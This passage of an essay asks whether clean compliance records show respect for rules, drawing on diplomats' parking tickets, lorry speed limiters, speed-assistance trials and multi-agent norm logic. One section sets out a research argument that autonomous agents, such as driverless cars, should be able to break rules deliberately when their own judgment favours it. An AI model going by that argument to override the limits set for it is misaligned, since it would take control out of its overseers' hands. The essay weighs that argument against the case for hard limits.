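The index is nevertheless a poor predictor of any one mission's record. Its raw correlation with tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly clean score, while Colombia had no unpaid tickets even though its score was worse than Egypt's.

Even without a legal penalty, a diplomat's parking record doesn't show how much he cares about the rule, because he may have other reasons to park legally. His own government might punish him, or newspapers at home might embarrass him. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about the parking violations, nearly all on the problem in general. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave New York sooner, and a former city official told them that missions rarely, if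 ever, punished anyone over tickets. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence is inconclusive. If fear of sanctions at home did restrain diplomats, their conduct would be better evidence of their country's tolerance of rule-breaking than of their own values.

Feelings about the United States may also matter. Missions from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar missions. In the 2006 version, diplomats from countries with unfavourable views of the United States had more unpaid tickets, and Fisman and Miguel suggested that some of them might enjoy breaking American rules. Such diplomats would have a negative *w*, like the teenager who climbs a fence because of the sign. This evidence came from only 42 countries, though, and the 2007 article gave it less emphasis because the result was not reliable in the count model.

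### After the city could remove plates

In October 2002 the State Department gave New York permission to revoke the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The authorities penalized 30 countries as a warning to others, and unpaid violations immediately fell by about 98%. Another new penalty, deducting 110% of a country's debt from its American aid, was never used. This was enforcement rather than regimentation, because diplomats could still park in front of a hydrant.

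The table implies that Kuwait's diplomats went from roughly 11,000 unpaid tickets in five years to about four in the next three years. Norway's had none in either period. Someone who saw only the later records could hardly tell Kuwait's mission from Norway's, and would probably judge Italy's the most lawless of the seven.

This can happen without any change in attitude. In a hypothetical example, two diplomats each save $20 by parking illegally. One gives the rule no weight, and the other gives it a weight of $30. With no penalty, *g* is 20, so the first diplomat parks illegally and the second does not. If the risk of losing the plates adds an expected cost of $50, *g* falls to −30 and both park legally. Their weights are still 0 and 30, but their records no longer differ. The penalty masks the first diplomat's disregard much as the lock masked the robot's, except that he could still break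 the rule if he were willing to risk losing his plates.

The speed of the fall supports this explanation, since diplomats from so many countries are unlikely to have acquired a new respect for parking rules within weeks. An earlier fall supports it too, because it also followed a change in the diplomats' circumstances. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, violations fell by roughly 80%, although the city had no new penalty. The fall was steepest among diplomats from countries with large Muslim populations, who may have wanted to avoid attention at a tense time. Violations rose again when the tension eased.

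If the old dispositions survived under the penalty, the missions that offended most before 2002 should still have offended somewhat more than others afterwards. Fisman and Miguel's regression suggests that they did. The proportional gap in tickets between more and less corrupt countries was almost the same in both periods, even though the absolute gap had nearly vanished. But there were so few tickets after 2002 that the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with the relationship between corruption and tickets having disappeared or doubled in strength.

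None of this proves that attitudes stayed the same until 2005. Diplomats are replaced over time, and people who park legally for three years may form a habit. The clearest test would be for the city to stop removing plates and see whether tickets increased again. Fisman and Miguel raise the possibility of a lasting change in norms but say that they cannot test it in their setting.

### What an unpaid ticket leaves out

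A ticket entered the data only if it went unpaid for at least 100 days, so a diplomat who blocked a driveway every morning but paid each fine within that time would not appear. Turkey and Oman had no unpaid tickets in the data before 2002, but according to Fisman and Miguel, their diplomats often parked illegally and then paid. An unpaid ticket records a breach of two rules, the ban on parking in certain places and the duty to pay the fine.

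This raises a doubt about the 98% fall, because diplomats might have kept parking illegally after 2002 but started paying their tickets, as some probably did. When Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, the estimated fall was smaller, but it still works out at about 94% a year. Assuming that the police ticketed as diligently as before, most of the fall came from diplomats parking illegally less often.

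The opportunity and need to park illegally also varied between missions. Each mission had two legal spaces at the UN, which might be enough for a staff of three but not for a staff of 25. Yet Chad, with two spaces for its two diplomats, still averaged about 126 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year. In a mission that small, the average may reflect one person's driving. A small mission with no unpaid tickets is just as hard to interpret, because its staff may have respected the rule, had no car or lived within walking distance.

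Albergaria and Fávero (2017), in *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’*, took up the problem of the zeros. They confirmed the original findings but also fitted "zero-inflated" models, which allow a zero to arise in two ways. Suppose a share π of missions could never produce an unpaid ticket, perhaps because nobody there drives, and each of the others has a chance *q* of producing none. The overall chance of a zero is then

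π + (1 − π)*q*.

Their tests favoured models of this kind over the simpler ones, which supports the suspicion that the clean records have more than one cause. The tests do not show why any particular mission had a clean record. The entry *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* in a database of replications lists no other reproduction of the study.

### Most diplomats had no unpaid tickets

Jensenius and Wood (2016), in *Caught in the Act but not Punished*, used Fisman and Miguel's data from before the crackdown to look at individual diplomats rather than country averages, which give the impression that whole missions ignored the rules. They suspected that violations depended on whether powerful people in a diplomat's country were used to escaping punishment, and that general corruption was only a rough proxy for this. They therefore sorted countries into four groups devised by the political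 scientist Michael Johnston.

| Position of elites at home | Examples | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per month | Diplomats with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly subject to the law | Norway, Japan | 0.14 | 92% |
| Somewhat less constrained | Italy, South Korea | 0.70 | 77% |
| Protected by connections | India, Russia | 1.06 | 80% |
| Effectively above the law | Kuwait, Nigeria | 1.91 | 61% |

The last two groups have similar scores on the corruption index, but diplomats from the last group averaged nearly twice as many unpaid tickets. This supports Jensenius and Wood's suspicion, although with only four groups, some other difference between the countries could explain the gap.

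Across all four groups, about 78% of the diplomats had no unpaid tickets. Even in the last group most had none, while about 3% averaged more than five a month. Jensenius and Wood conclude that most diplomats paid their tickets, but in these data someone who paid every ticket looks the same as someone who never got one. The share with no unpaid tickets is probably also too high, because the individual data contain only 17,972 of the more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The missing tickets include those for cars that belonged to missions and for drivers whose names the researchers could not match.

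Taken at face value, the figures show how well a diplomat's record distinguished the groups while there was no penalty. Suppose a diplomat is equally likely to come from the first group or the last. Learning that he has no unpaid tickets only lowers the chance that he comes from the last group from 50% to about 40%. Learning that he averages more than one a month raises it to about 96%. As in the hospital, a breach was much more informative than a clean record. But here the clean record was weak evidence even though nothing prevented illegal parking, because most diplomats in both groups had no unpaid tickets.

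### Whether the disposition itself moved

A diplomat's early record was also an unreliable guide to his later conduct. Few newcomers from any group had unpaid tickets in their first three months. Diplomats from the last two groups began to accumulate them soon afterwards, and those from the first two after about six to twelve months. Jensenius and Wood call this "constraint decay". They compare the diplomats to someone from a culture where men and women avoid touching, who starts shaking hands for business and hesitates a little less each time.

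Fisman and Miguel also found that diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in the city, though the size of the increase is unclear. Their text gives 8.4% for each extra month, but their table uses the logarithm of time, which would mean only about 6% more tickets for each *doubling* of a diplomat's stay. In 2006 they reported a greater increase among diplomats from more corrupt countries, but in 2007 they reported the opposite. This may be partly because the 2007 model compared proportional increases, which can easily be large when someone starts with very few violations. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2007 article reports similar results from a linear model.

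Even a definite rise in tickets could have two explanations. A new arrival may not realise that nobody will make him pay, so he takes into account a penalty that does not exist. When he learns the truth, *g* rises and *w* stays the same, because his mistaken belief had only been masking his disposition. He may also come to care less about the rule after months of watching colleagues ignore it, which means *w* has fallen. Both changes could happen to the same person.

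Diplomats from the first group who had more than one unpaid ticket averaged little more than one in the first month they offended, and then waited about eight months on average between their first violation and their second. If they had only discovered that illegal parking was free, they might have done it whenever it was convenient. They seem more like people who still gave the rule some weight and broke it when they were in a hurry, though they may also have seldom driven. The average gap before the third violation was shorter, at about five months. Their regard for the rule may have been fading, but this average also leaves out everyone who stopped at two violations.

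## Speed limiters: making a breach physically impossible

Despite New York's penalty, a diplomat who was willing to lose his plates could still park at any fire hydrant. A speed limiter, by contrast, physically holds a lorry below a set maximum speed, so on a level motorway with a limit of 90 km/h, even a driver who gives the limit no weight cannot break it.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992), still in force as amended, requires speed limiters that prevent lorries from exceeding 90 km/h and buses and coaches from exceeding 100 km/h. The rule applied only to the heaviest vehicles until the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) extended it to those over 3.5 tonnes.

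Lorries need limiters because an engine that can pull a full load uphill can also drive the lorry on level ground faster than its brakes and tyres can handle. The limiter leaves the engine's power intact, just as the locked ward door left the hospital robot's wheels in place. The 1992 directive exempts vehicles whose construction makes them unable to exceed the maximum speed, and these are more like the robot without wheels.

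This difference matters if somebody tampers with the limiter. According to the directive's preamble, limiters serve no purpose unless they give an adequate guarantee against fraud, and only approved workshops may install them. So even a physical limit depends partly on people obeying the rule against tampering.

### What a single maximum leaves open

A fixed limiter doesn't adjust to the speed limit of each road, so a lorry with its limiter set to 90 km/h can still do 90 in a town where the limit is 50. Even on a motorway, the limiter prevents every breach only if the legal limit is at least as high as its setting. If a country limits lorries to 80 km/h, a driver can exceed that by 10.

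Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Speed Limitation Devices*, an evaluation for the European Commission, could not estimate how much speed limiters had affected actual speeds because the historical data were inadequate. It instead compared theoretical speed distributions and estimated that limiters would reduce fatal accidents involving heavy goods vehicles on motorways by 9%.

Intelligent speed assistance works out the local speed limit from signs, a digital map or both, and then warns the driver or limits the vehicle's speed. According to the Council of the European Union (2021), new types of vehicle must have it from 6 July 2022, and all new vehicles from 7 July 2024.

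The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers remain able to exceed the speed the system prompts. They can also switch the system off, but it must come back on each time they start the vehicle.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets a manufacturer choose between a system that only warns the driver and one that controls speed. With the most familiar warning system, a driver slightly over the limit sees a flashing light and hears a sound after about six seconds, or three seconds if he is 30% over. The sound must stop within five seconds, even if he is still speeding, so as not to annoy him. Speed control starts to reduce engine power within 1.5 seconds, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer may not make him press it to the floor, although the driver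 can choose that stricter setting.

| Device | Uses the local limit? | Can the driver break a 90 km/h limit? | Can the driver break a 50 km/h limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lorry limiter set at 90 | No | No, on level ground | Yes |
| Speed assistance that warns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed assistance that reduces power | Yes | Yes, by pressing harder | Yes, by pressing harder |
| Speed assistance with no override | Yes | No, if it has the right limit | No, if it has the right limit |

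The last row describes a system that EU law does not require. One reason for caution is that such a system, unlike a fixed limiter, can get the speed limit wrong. To be approved, speed assistance must identify the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. A driver can override a system that mistakes a motorway for a side street, but without an override the driver would be stuck at 30 km/h among much faster traffic.

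A lorry with both a speed limiter and speed assistance can still break the speed limit without either device acting. The assistance stops acting from 9 km/h below the limiter's setting unless the speed limit comes from an explicit sign. So if national law limits lorries to 80 km/h but no sign gives that figure, a driver doing 85 gets neither a warning nor any resistance.

### Who overrode speed assistance in Britain

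British researchers switched speed assistance off again to see what drivers did, a test that was missing in New York. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation*, analysed 79 drivers, 44 men and 35 women, who each drove a modified Škoda for six months. Some were private motorists and others drove for work, in Leeds or Leicestershire. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

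While the limiter was on, the car compared the power the driver asked for with the power needed to hold the speed limit, and used whichever was lower. It also braked if the car went more than 2% over the limit. The driver could override the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter resumed when the driver pressed another button or the car dropped below the limit.

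The cars covered 570,660 km. With the system on, drivers drove a significantly smaller share of their distance above the limit on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. The changes on 20 and 60 mph roads were not significant, and there had been little speeding on 60 mph roads before. In the last month speeding rose again, and the group as a whole showed no lasting reduction compared with the first month.

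We would expect this if the system had only masked the drivers' dispositions, but it could also mean that much of the speeding was unintentional. A driver who drifts up to 35 mph because he isn't watching the speedometer may care a good deal about the limit. Speed assistance would correct him without his ever wanting to override it, and he would start to drift again once it was switched off.

Overriding the limiter takes a deliberate act, so it is better evidence of a driver's attitude than speeding is. Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads, though even there for less than a fifth of the distance. Men did so more than women, younger drivers more than older ones, and private motorists slightly more than fleet drivers. People who had said before the trial that they intended to speed also overrode it more. Carsten and colleagues conclude that those who might benefit most from the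 system tended to use it least. *Would those who need ISA use it* found the same pattern with a voluntary system, which drivers engaged for about half of their driving time. Those who admitted to enjoying speeding were less likely to use it.

The results varied by type of road. On 30 mph roads, drivers who intended to speed overrode the system about as much as the others, and the two groups differed only on 70 mph roads. Fleet drivers overrode it less than private motorists in town but more on fast roads. Carsten and colleagues suggest that fleet drivers may have learned to take urban limits seriously while feeling little guilt about speeding on motorways. If so, a single score for "respect for speed limits" would misdescribe fleet drivers.

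Drivers' questionnaire answers only modestly predicted their behaviour. In the first month, drivers with stronger moral objections to speeding did less of it, but the correlation was −0.37, or about 14% of the variation. Stated intentions accounted for 11%. At the end of the trial, drivers reported their weakest intention to speed and fewer driving violations than before, even though the cars' records showed that speeding had returned. The violations questionnaire covered much more than speeding, so the drop in reported violations need not conflict with the records, but anyone relying on the questionnaires alone would probably have concluded that the system had reformed its users.

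Drivers may also have replaced some of their speeding with other violations. In one of the four trials, observers riding along on a fixed route saw drivers go through amber lights more often when the system was on, possibly to make up lost time, though the number of cases was small. All the drivers had volunteered or come from a few local employers, so the people most hostile to speed control were probably not in the sample.

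### What a limiter hides about the driver

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot brought the distinction between regimentation and its alternatives into computing in 1993. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues explain it in *Regulated MAS* with the example of a bank. The bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, which is regimentation, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. The bank needs him to choose not to, which they call "regulation". One way to bring this about is enforcement, such as penalties for bad cheques.

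Like Sifakis with his concrete barrier, they compare a constraint that nobody can violate to a physical law. The lorry driver's case is slightly different, because the 90 km/h limit remains an ordinary law and the limiter is a separate device that prevents breaches of it. When he drives at 90, he still complies with the law, but we can't tell from this whether he would obey it without the limiter.

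Suppose that one lorry driver respects speed limits and another ignores them. On the motorway both drive at 90 all morning, and their employer cannot tell them apart. Then they turn off towards the same village, where the limit is 50. One slows to 50 and the other goes through at 75. Because the limiter regiments only the motorway limit, the employer can learn more from five minutes in the village than from the whole morning. (A police camera at the entrance to the village could hide the difference again, as New York's penalty did among diplomats.)

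Regimentation may leave evidence of attempts even when it prevents breaches. The pedal in the British test cars vibrated when the driver asked for at least 40% more power than the limit allowed. A log of these vibrations would be imperfect evidence of who was trying to go faster, since a driver might keep his foot down simply because he knows that the device will hold the speed. European rules bar speed assistance systems from keeping data on particular speeding incidents, except what the systems need to work or what other vehicle rules require. Manufacturers had to report how much of the time or distance drivers observed or overrode the limit, and the authorities combined these figures before passing them on. The combined figures could show how often drivers as a whole override the system, but not which drivers do.

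### Three cars that break the speed limit

Some researchers think it is a mistake to make every rule impossible to break. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and argue that an intelligent agent should be capable of it. Three of their examples involve driverless cars. One taxi speeds to arrive sooner on an empty, dry road with a 50 km/h limit. Another speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The third car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show that he is rich enough for the law not to apply to him.

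Each car represents a different type of disobedience. A fourth type, civil disobedience, needs an example without a car, in which activists promote cancer self-examination and the acceptance of breastfeeding by posting images of breasts on a platform that bans them.

| Type | Example | Openness | Attitude to the penalty | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Speeding to arrive sooner | Hidden | Hopes to avoid it, or thinks it worth paying | Penalty, and a check on the monitoring |
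| Norm exception | Speeding in a medical emergency | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | Waiver, with the breach still on record |
| Civil disobedience | Posting banned images in protest | Public | Accepts it | Penalty, and a review of the rule |
| Trolling | Speeding to show off | Public | Wants it | Penalty, with no say in reforming the rule |

An authority classifies violations by checking the agent's stated reasons against the evidence. If it accepts a justification, it can waive the penalty. Otherwise, it looks for an acceptable excuse, which would make the violation unintentional, and then for signs of protest or trolling. Any other violation counts as direct disobedience, including one where the agent claims an emergency that the evidence does not support.

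These types classify breaches rather than dispositions. A taxi that ignores speed limits would get the same waiver on the way to hospital as a taxi that normally keeps to them. The show-off does not disregard the limit, because he wants to break it, like the teenager who climbs a fence because of the sign. If the city raised the limit, his car would have to go faster to break it.

With an accurate limiter and no override, all three cars would do 50. That would stop the show-off, but it would also delay the patient, by four and a half minutes on a 10 km journey that could have been driven at 80 km/h. Slavkovik and colleagues object to replacing norms with constraints partly because designers can write constraints that fit every situation only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, breaking the rule will sometimes be the responsible thing to do. They think the temptation to use constraints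 instead of norms is greatest in digital environments, where people are easier to constrain than in the physical world, and they warn that making disobedience impossible can violate people's basic rights and make society less safe.

They also value breaches as information. If many agents break a rule for good reasons, the rule may be badly designed, and if many break it by accident, they may not know the rule exists. An authority that makes breaches impossible loses this information, though it could recover some of it by recording blocked requests and asking agents why they made them. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the scheme on a working system. They acknowledge that the scheme assumes the authority is infallible and gives agents no way to contest a decision.

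*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh) defends justified breaches with court cases. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Vermont Supreme Court, 1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified using the dock, so it was not trespass. A steel barrier around the dock would have made it impossible for the family to break the rule, but they would have been no safer.

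Singh and Singh do not think a good intention is enough to justify breaking a rule. If a driverless car crosses onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, they would ask whether a collision was imminent, whether the car's system had judged that it was, and whether it was wise to risk several head-on crashes to prevent a minor one. They also limit the duty to break a rule to cases where obeying it would cause foreseeable harm.

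### When the harm cannot be undone

The case for hard limits is strongest when a breach could do grave or permanent harm, because a penalty comes only after the breach. A fine can deter a taxi company from speeding, but it cannot undo a pedestrian's death. It also does not deter someone who wants to be seen paying it. If the British trial is a guide, a limit that drivers can override will restrain the most determined speeders least.

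A hard speed limit blocks speeding even in an emergency, but a limit that drivers can override also lets them speed for convenience. A rough calculation can compare the harms. Suppose people make a million car trips. On 20 of them, speeding in a medical emergency raises the passenger's chance of survival by five percentage points, so an override saves one life on average. Drivers also use the override for convenience on 50,000 trips, each time with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody, which causes half a death on average. The override is therefore worth keeping. If each crash killed ten times as many people, the override would cause five deaths for each life it saved, and the hard limit would be better.

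EU law already makes a distinction of this kind. It lets countries require a limiter setting below 90 km/h for lorries that carry only dangerous goods, even though their drivers may care about speed limits as much as other drivers do.

Permanent harm also makes it harder to learn from experience. If an override mainly causes minor damage, a city can allow it for a year, count the good and bad uses, and then decide whether to keep it. It cannot responsibly run that trial when the first breach might kill hundreds of people. The argument that breaches are informative is much weaker in such cases, because the information would come too late.

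Lawmakers can also allow for some justified breaches in advance. The Council of the European Communities exempted the vehicles of the armed forces, the police, and fire and other emergency services from the limiter rule. This works for exceptions that lawmakers can foresee, but it would not help the taxi with a sick passenger. On two bus routes, Transport for London tried a more flexible form of speed assistance that drivers could override only in an emergency. Carsten (2018) reports that it improved compliance with speed limits, though less on downhill stretches, because the system only stopped buses from accelerating under power.

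A hard limit can also create new dangers. Comte (2001) found that drivers with mandatory speed control felt more frustrated and thought they were losing time, which may explain why they began to accept riskier gaps in traffic. Drivers who admitted to speeding were especially keen on having an override. *Simulator Trials* found that drivers with speed assistance on had to abandon overtaking more often, probably because they ran out of road. They also spent longer in a hazardous marked area and cut in more sharply in front of the car they had passed. The limiter restricted their own speed, but their ability to pass safely also depended on the speed of the car in front.

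## Trains in a tunnel: when other agents decide whether a rule is broken

The movements of other agents can determine whether an act is safe, as in overtaking, and under some rules they also determine whether the act is a breach.

In a constructed example, two trains share a single-track tunnel, and a rule forbids each driver to enter while the other train is inside. Olga ignores the rule and drives in whenever she reaches the tunnel. Tom's train is inside on 10% of the occasions when she arrives, independently on each trip, so she breaks the rule on 10% of her trips. The chance that she breaks it at least once in 20 trips is

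1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or about 88%. (Automatic brakes stop the trains before they collide, so she survives to make all 20.)

Now suppose that Tom gets a warning whenever Olga is approaching, and always leaves the tunnel or waits outside it until she has passed. Olga then never breaks the rule, however many trips she makes. She enters the tunnel on every trip, but Tom's movements ensure that the rule never forbids her to. The hospital robot, by contrast, stayed out of the ward because the door was locked. To find out whether Olga's clean record is evidence that she follows the rule, her supervisor would have to read Tom's log as well as hers.

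### Rules as forbidden transitions

Computer scientists often describe such cases with a *transition system*, which consists of states and the single steps, called transitions, that lead from one state to the next. *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* uses such a model, in which two trains on circular tracks share a narrow tunnel. Suppose Olga's and Tom's trains can each be away from the tunnel, waiting at its mouth or inside it, which gives nine states. In one step, each train either stays where it is or moves to its next position, so each state has four transitions.

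The rule forbids four transitions. In two, Olga is waiting while Tom is in the tunnel, and she drives in as he either stays or leaves. In the other two, Olga and Tom swap roles.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, define a normative system in much the same way. Their function δ maps each state *s* to the set δ(*s*) of joint actions (one action by each agent) that the rules disallow there. They require that δ(*s*) never contain every joint action available in *s*, so the agents always have a permitted way to continue. Applying the rules deletes the disallowed transitions, which amounts to regimentation. To let agents choose whether to comply, Huang and colleagues suggest giving each joint action a cost for every agent.

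Another way to allow for disregard is to delete only the forbidden moves of the agents who comply. Let *R* be the set of all transitions and *F* the set of forbidden ones. For any group *C*, let *F*<sub>C</sub> be the transitions in *F* where a member of *C* makes the forbidden move. If exactly the members of *C* comply, the transitions that remain are

*R* − *F*<sub>C</sub>.

If both drivers comply, all four forbidden transitions disappear. If only Tom complies, his two disappear and Olga's two remain. Olga disregards the rule, so she can still break it, but the model does not determine whether she will. If Tom always gives way, she never breaks it, because the trains never reach the states where her forbidden transitions begin.

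The trains can meet in the tunnel even if both drivers follow this rule. If both trains are waiting and drive in during the same step, neither driver enters while the other is inside, so neither breaks the rule. The railway could prevent this with a tie-break, such as requiring Tom to let Olga go first when both are waiting.

Some purposes need a rule that changes over time. Huang and colleagues give the example of a producer who can fill only one order at a time for two customers who want the same goods. When both orders are open, a fixed rule can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second or forbid neither. If it forbids serving one of them, that customer may never get anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may keep serving the same customer forever. In each case, one customer can get nothing even though everybody complies. A rule that makes the customers take turns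 solves the problem, but it requires keeping track of whose turn it is.

### How many agents can ignore the rules

Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge studied how well a normative system withstands disobedience. They defined *k*-robustness, which *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes as a measure of whether a system still functions when a certain number of agents fail to comply. In terms of transitions, we can call a set of rules *k*-robust for some purpose if the remaining transitions *R* − *F*<sub>C</sub> guarantee that purpose for every group *C* that includes all but at most *k* of the agents, no matter which agents ignore the rules.

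Suppose the purpose is to keep the two trains from ever being in the tunnel together. We can ignore the automatic brakes, since they act only after a train has entered. With the tie-break added, the rules achieve this purpose if both drivers comply, so they are 0-robust. They are not 1-robust, because if Olga ignores them, she can enter while Tom is inside, even if he complies. Tom gave way to her in the opening example, but the rules did not require him to, and robustness depends only on what the rules require.

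The railway could make the rules more robust by adding a signaller with a duty to divert any train into a siding if it would otherwise join another in the tunnel.

| Who ignores the rules | Can both trains be in the tunnel together? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| One driver | No, because the signaller diverts a train |
| The signaller | No, because both drivers wait |
| Both drivers | No, because the signaller diverts a train |
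| The signaller and one driver | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

These rules are 1-robust but not 2-robust. They still work if both drivers disregard them, but they fail if the signaller and one driver do. The value of *k* alone therefore doesn't show that the signaller's attitude to the rules matters more than either driver's.

Robustness is also a poor guide to how many breaches will occur. The two-driver rules are not 1-robust, but they may never be broken if Tom keeps giving way. Conversely, if the purpose is only to prevent collisions, the automatic brakes achieve it however many drivers ignore the rule, but Olga would still break the rule on 10% of her trips.

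### When everyone obeys but moves can fail

Fernandez and colleagues assume that every agent obeys, and ask how much the agents can still get in one another's way. They call a set of restrictions on agents' actions a *social law*. Under a given law, let *E*<sub>i</sub> be the total reward that agent *i* can expect if it plans as though all the others followed some default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The environment is α-robust if each agent can count on at least

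α × *E*<sub>i</sub>

when all the agents carry out their best solo plans at the same time. If a train could earn £1,000 a day with the line to itself, and is sure of an average of at least £900 when both trains run and both drivers obey, the environment is 0.9-robust for that train. (These sums are invented.)

They illustrate the idea with two agents in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching the other's corner, but if they land on the same square, they get stuck there and receive nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself a reward above 0, because the other might move to the same square. A law that allows only clockwise movement keeps them apart, and both get their reward.

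The experiments use longer grids in which a move may fail and take the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. When moves never fail and each agent has its own lane, α is 1. When moves can fail, none of the laws tried for fast-moving agents could guarantee perfect robustness, even though every agent obeyed, so a collision does not prove that any agent disregarded a rule.

They also tested a law that made agents move slowly. Slow moves have a higher cost than fast ones but no risk of slipping. For agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes, the law was worthwhile when fast moves succeeded only 60% or 80% of the time. For agents changing corners under the clockwise rule, it helped on small grids but not on large ones, where the extra cost outweighed the benefit. Without the clockwise rule, it only increased the cost. These were all toy environments, and the method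 requires a full model of how the world works.

Ågotnes and his colleagues' measure counts how many agents may disobey, while α measures how much obedient agents may lose. Neither gives Olga's 88%, which also depends on how often she takes a forbidden move when she has the chance and how often Tom gives her that chance.

### Rules for the system and rules for one agent

Suppose the railway rewrites its rule so that no driver may *be* in the tunnel while another train is there. If Olga drives in behind Tom, both are breaking the rule, although all Tom did was enter an empty tunnel.

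Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States*, distinguish norms on actions, such as a ban on smoking, from norms on states, such as a limit of four people in a lift. When a fifth person steps into the lift, all five are in a forbidden state, even though four of them only stood there. The framework colours acceptable states and transitions green and unacceptable ones red. In earlier versions, a green transition from a green state had to lead to a green state. Kulicki and colleagues make this requirement optional, though they think it is generally desirable. The requirement implies that the transition in which the fifth person enters the lift is red, but it doesn't identify who is at fault.

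Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and one of Kulicki's co-authors, had addressed that problem in a chapter of *Engineering Societies in the Agents World VIII* (2008). He separates *system norms*, which express a designer's view of how the whole system should behave, from *agent-specific norms*, which guide one agent's conduct. A transition may combine several agents' actions, and each agent's part can be green or red under that agent's own norms.

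Sergot's example has two rooms, left and right, with a door between them. Two male agents, m1 and m2, and a female agent, f1, move between the rooms. The system norm is that a male and a female agent must never be alone together in a room. Four of the eight possible arrangements break this norm.

The agents cannot simply adopt this norm as their own, because an agent that enters an empty room does not know who will come in next. Sergot therefore argues that agent-specific norms must refer to what the agent can perceive and do. He supposes that all the agents can perceive a signal, such as a klaxon, when a male and a female are alone together. Every male agent must then move to the room on his left, if there is one, and every female agent to the room on her right. At other times they may go wherever they like.

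Suppose that all three are in the left-hand room and m2 leaves. This leaves m1 and f1 alone, so the system norm is broken, but none of the three has broken an agent-specific norm, because the klaxon had not yet sounded. Sergot says that in some sense m2 acted wrongly. If the door were wide enough for several agents at once, he adds, it would be much less clear who was to blame, since m1 or f1 could have followed m2 out. (For f1 this would help only if m1 came too, since otherwise she would be alone with m2.)

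Sergot also considers a rule that makes the whole transition red whenever any agent's part in it is red. He treats this rule as optional but uses it in the example. Even with this rule, a transition can be red when no agent's part in it is red, as m2's departure shows. A designer therefore cannot assume that a system will behave acceptably just because each agent follows its own rules.

### Two agents and one narrow door

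If several agents can use the door at once, the agent-specific norms work well. Sergot argues that with any finite row of rooms, obedient agents will always get out of a forbidden arrangement, because in the worst case all the males end up separated from all the females. They can still mingle again afterwards.

Things change if only one agent can pass through the door at a time. Just after m2 leaves, m1 and f1 are on the left and m2 is on the right. There is no room further left, so m1 must stay where he is. But m2 must go left and f1 must go right, and they cannot both use the door at once. There are four possibilities.

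| Who uses the door | m1, who must stay | m2, who must go left | f1, who must go right | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m2 | Complies | Complies | Fails | Permitted: all three are on the left |
| f1 | Complies | Fails | Complies | Forbidden: f1 and m2 are alone on the right |
| m1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Permitted: f1 is alone on the left |
| Nobody | Complies | Fails | Fails | Forbidden: m1 and f1 are still alone |

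At least one agent fails whatever happens. By obeying his rule, m2 prevents f1 from obeying hers. In the third row, all three agents break their rules, yet the system returns to a permitted arrangement. The number of individual failures is therefore a poor guide to how well the system is doing.

Sergot distinguishes agents that do their best but fail because of what others do from agents that could have complied but did not. When m2 uses the door, f1 could not have complied. When nobody moves, either f1 or m2 could have gone through, and Sergot's diagram marks both failures as "sub-standard". It also marks m1's move in the third row as sub-standard, because nobody prevented him from staying put.

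This classification does not depend on what the agents think. In a later talk, *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems*, Sergot (2010) calls the kind of agency he studies "unwitting", which can mean both inadvertent and unaware. His logic expresses claims such as "agent *x* brings it about that *A*" for people, software and simple reactive devices. It can therefore describe m2 as responsible for f1's failure even if m2 has never heard of her rule. The logic does not represent enough to determine whether f1 *disregarded* her rule.

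### Whether an unavoidable failure is a violation

Many people would say that f1 did not violate her rule when m2 was in the doorway, because "ought" implies "can". Von Wright's version of that principle requires only general ability, so on his version the rule still binds her, just as the order bound the strong swimmer tied to a tree.

On a stricter version, an agent violates a rule only if it could have complied on that occasion. The four rows of the table show why this is hard to apply. We could ask whether f1 could have complied given what the others actually did. By that test, she commits no violation when m1 or m2 uses the door, but when nobody moves, both she and m2 commit one. Either of them could have complied, but not both, so it may seem odd to count two violations.

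Another test would count f1 as breaking the rule only if she could have complied *whatever the others did*, but this would excuse almost any failure to perform a duty that someone else could have obstructed. f1 fails this condition because m2 might always have got to the door before her, and m2 fails it too. So neither would count as breaking the rule, even if both stood still all day because they did not care about it.

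The test that holds the others' actions fixed seems better, but it reveals little about attitudes. Suppose f1 gives her rule no weight and does not intend to move, and m2 then happens to walk through the door. She could not have left if she had tried, so she passes the test. She is like Locke's man in the locked room, except that he complied with his rule by staying, while hers requires her to leave.

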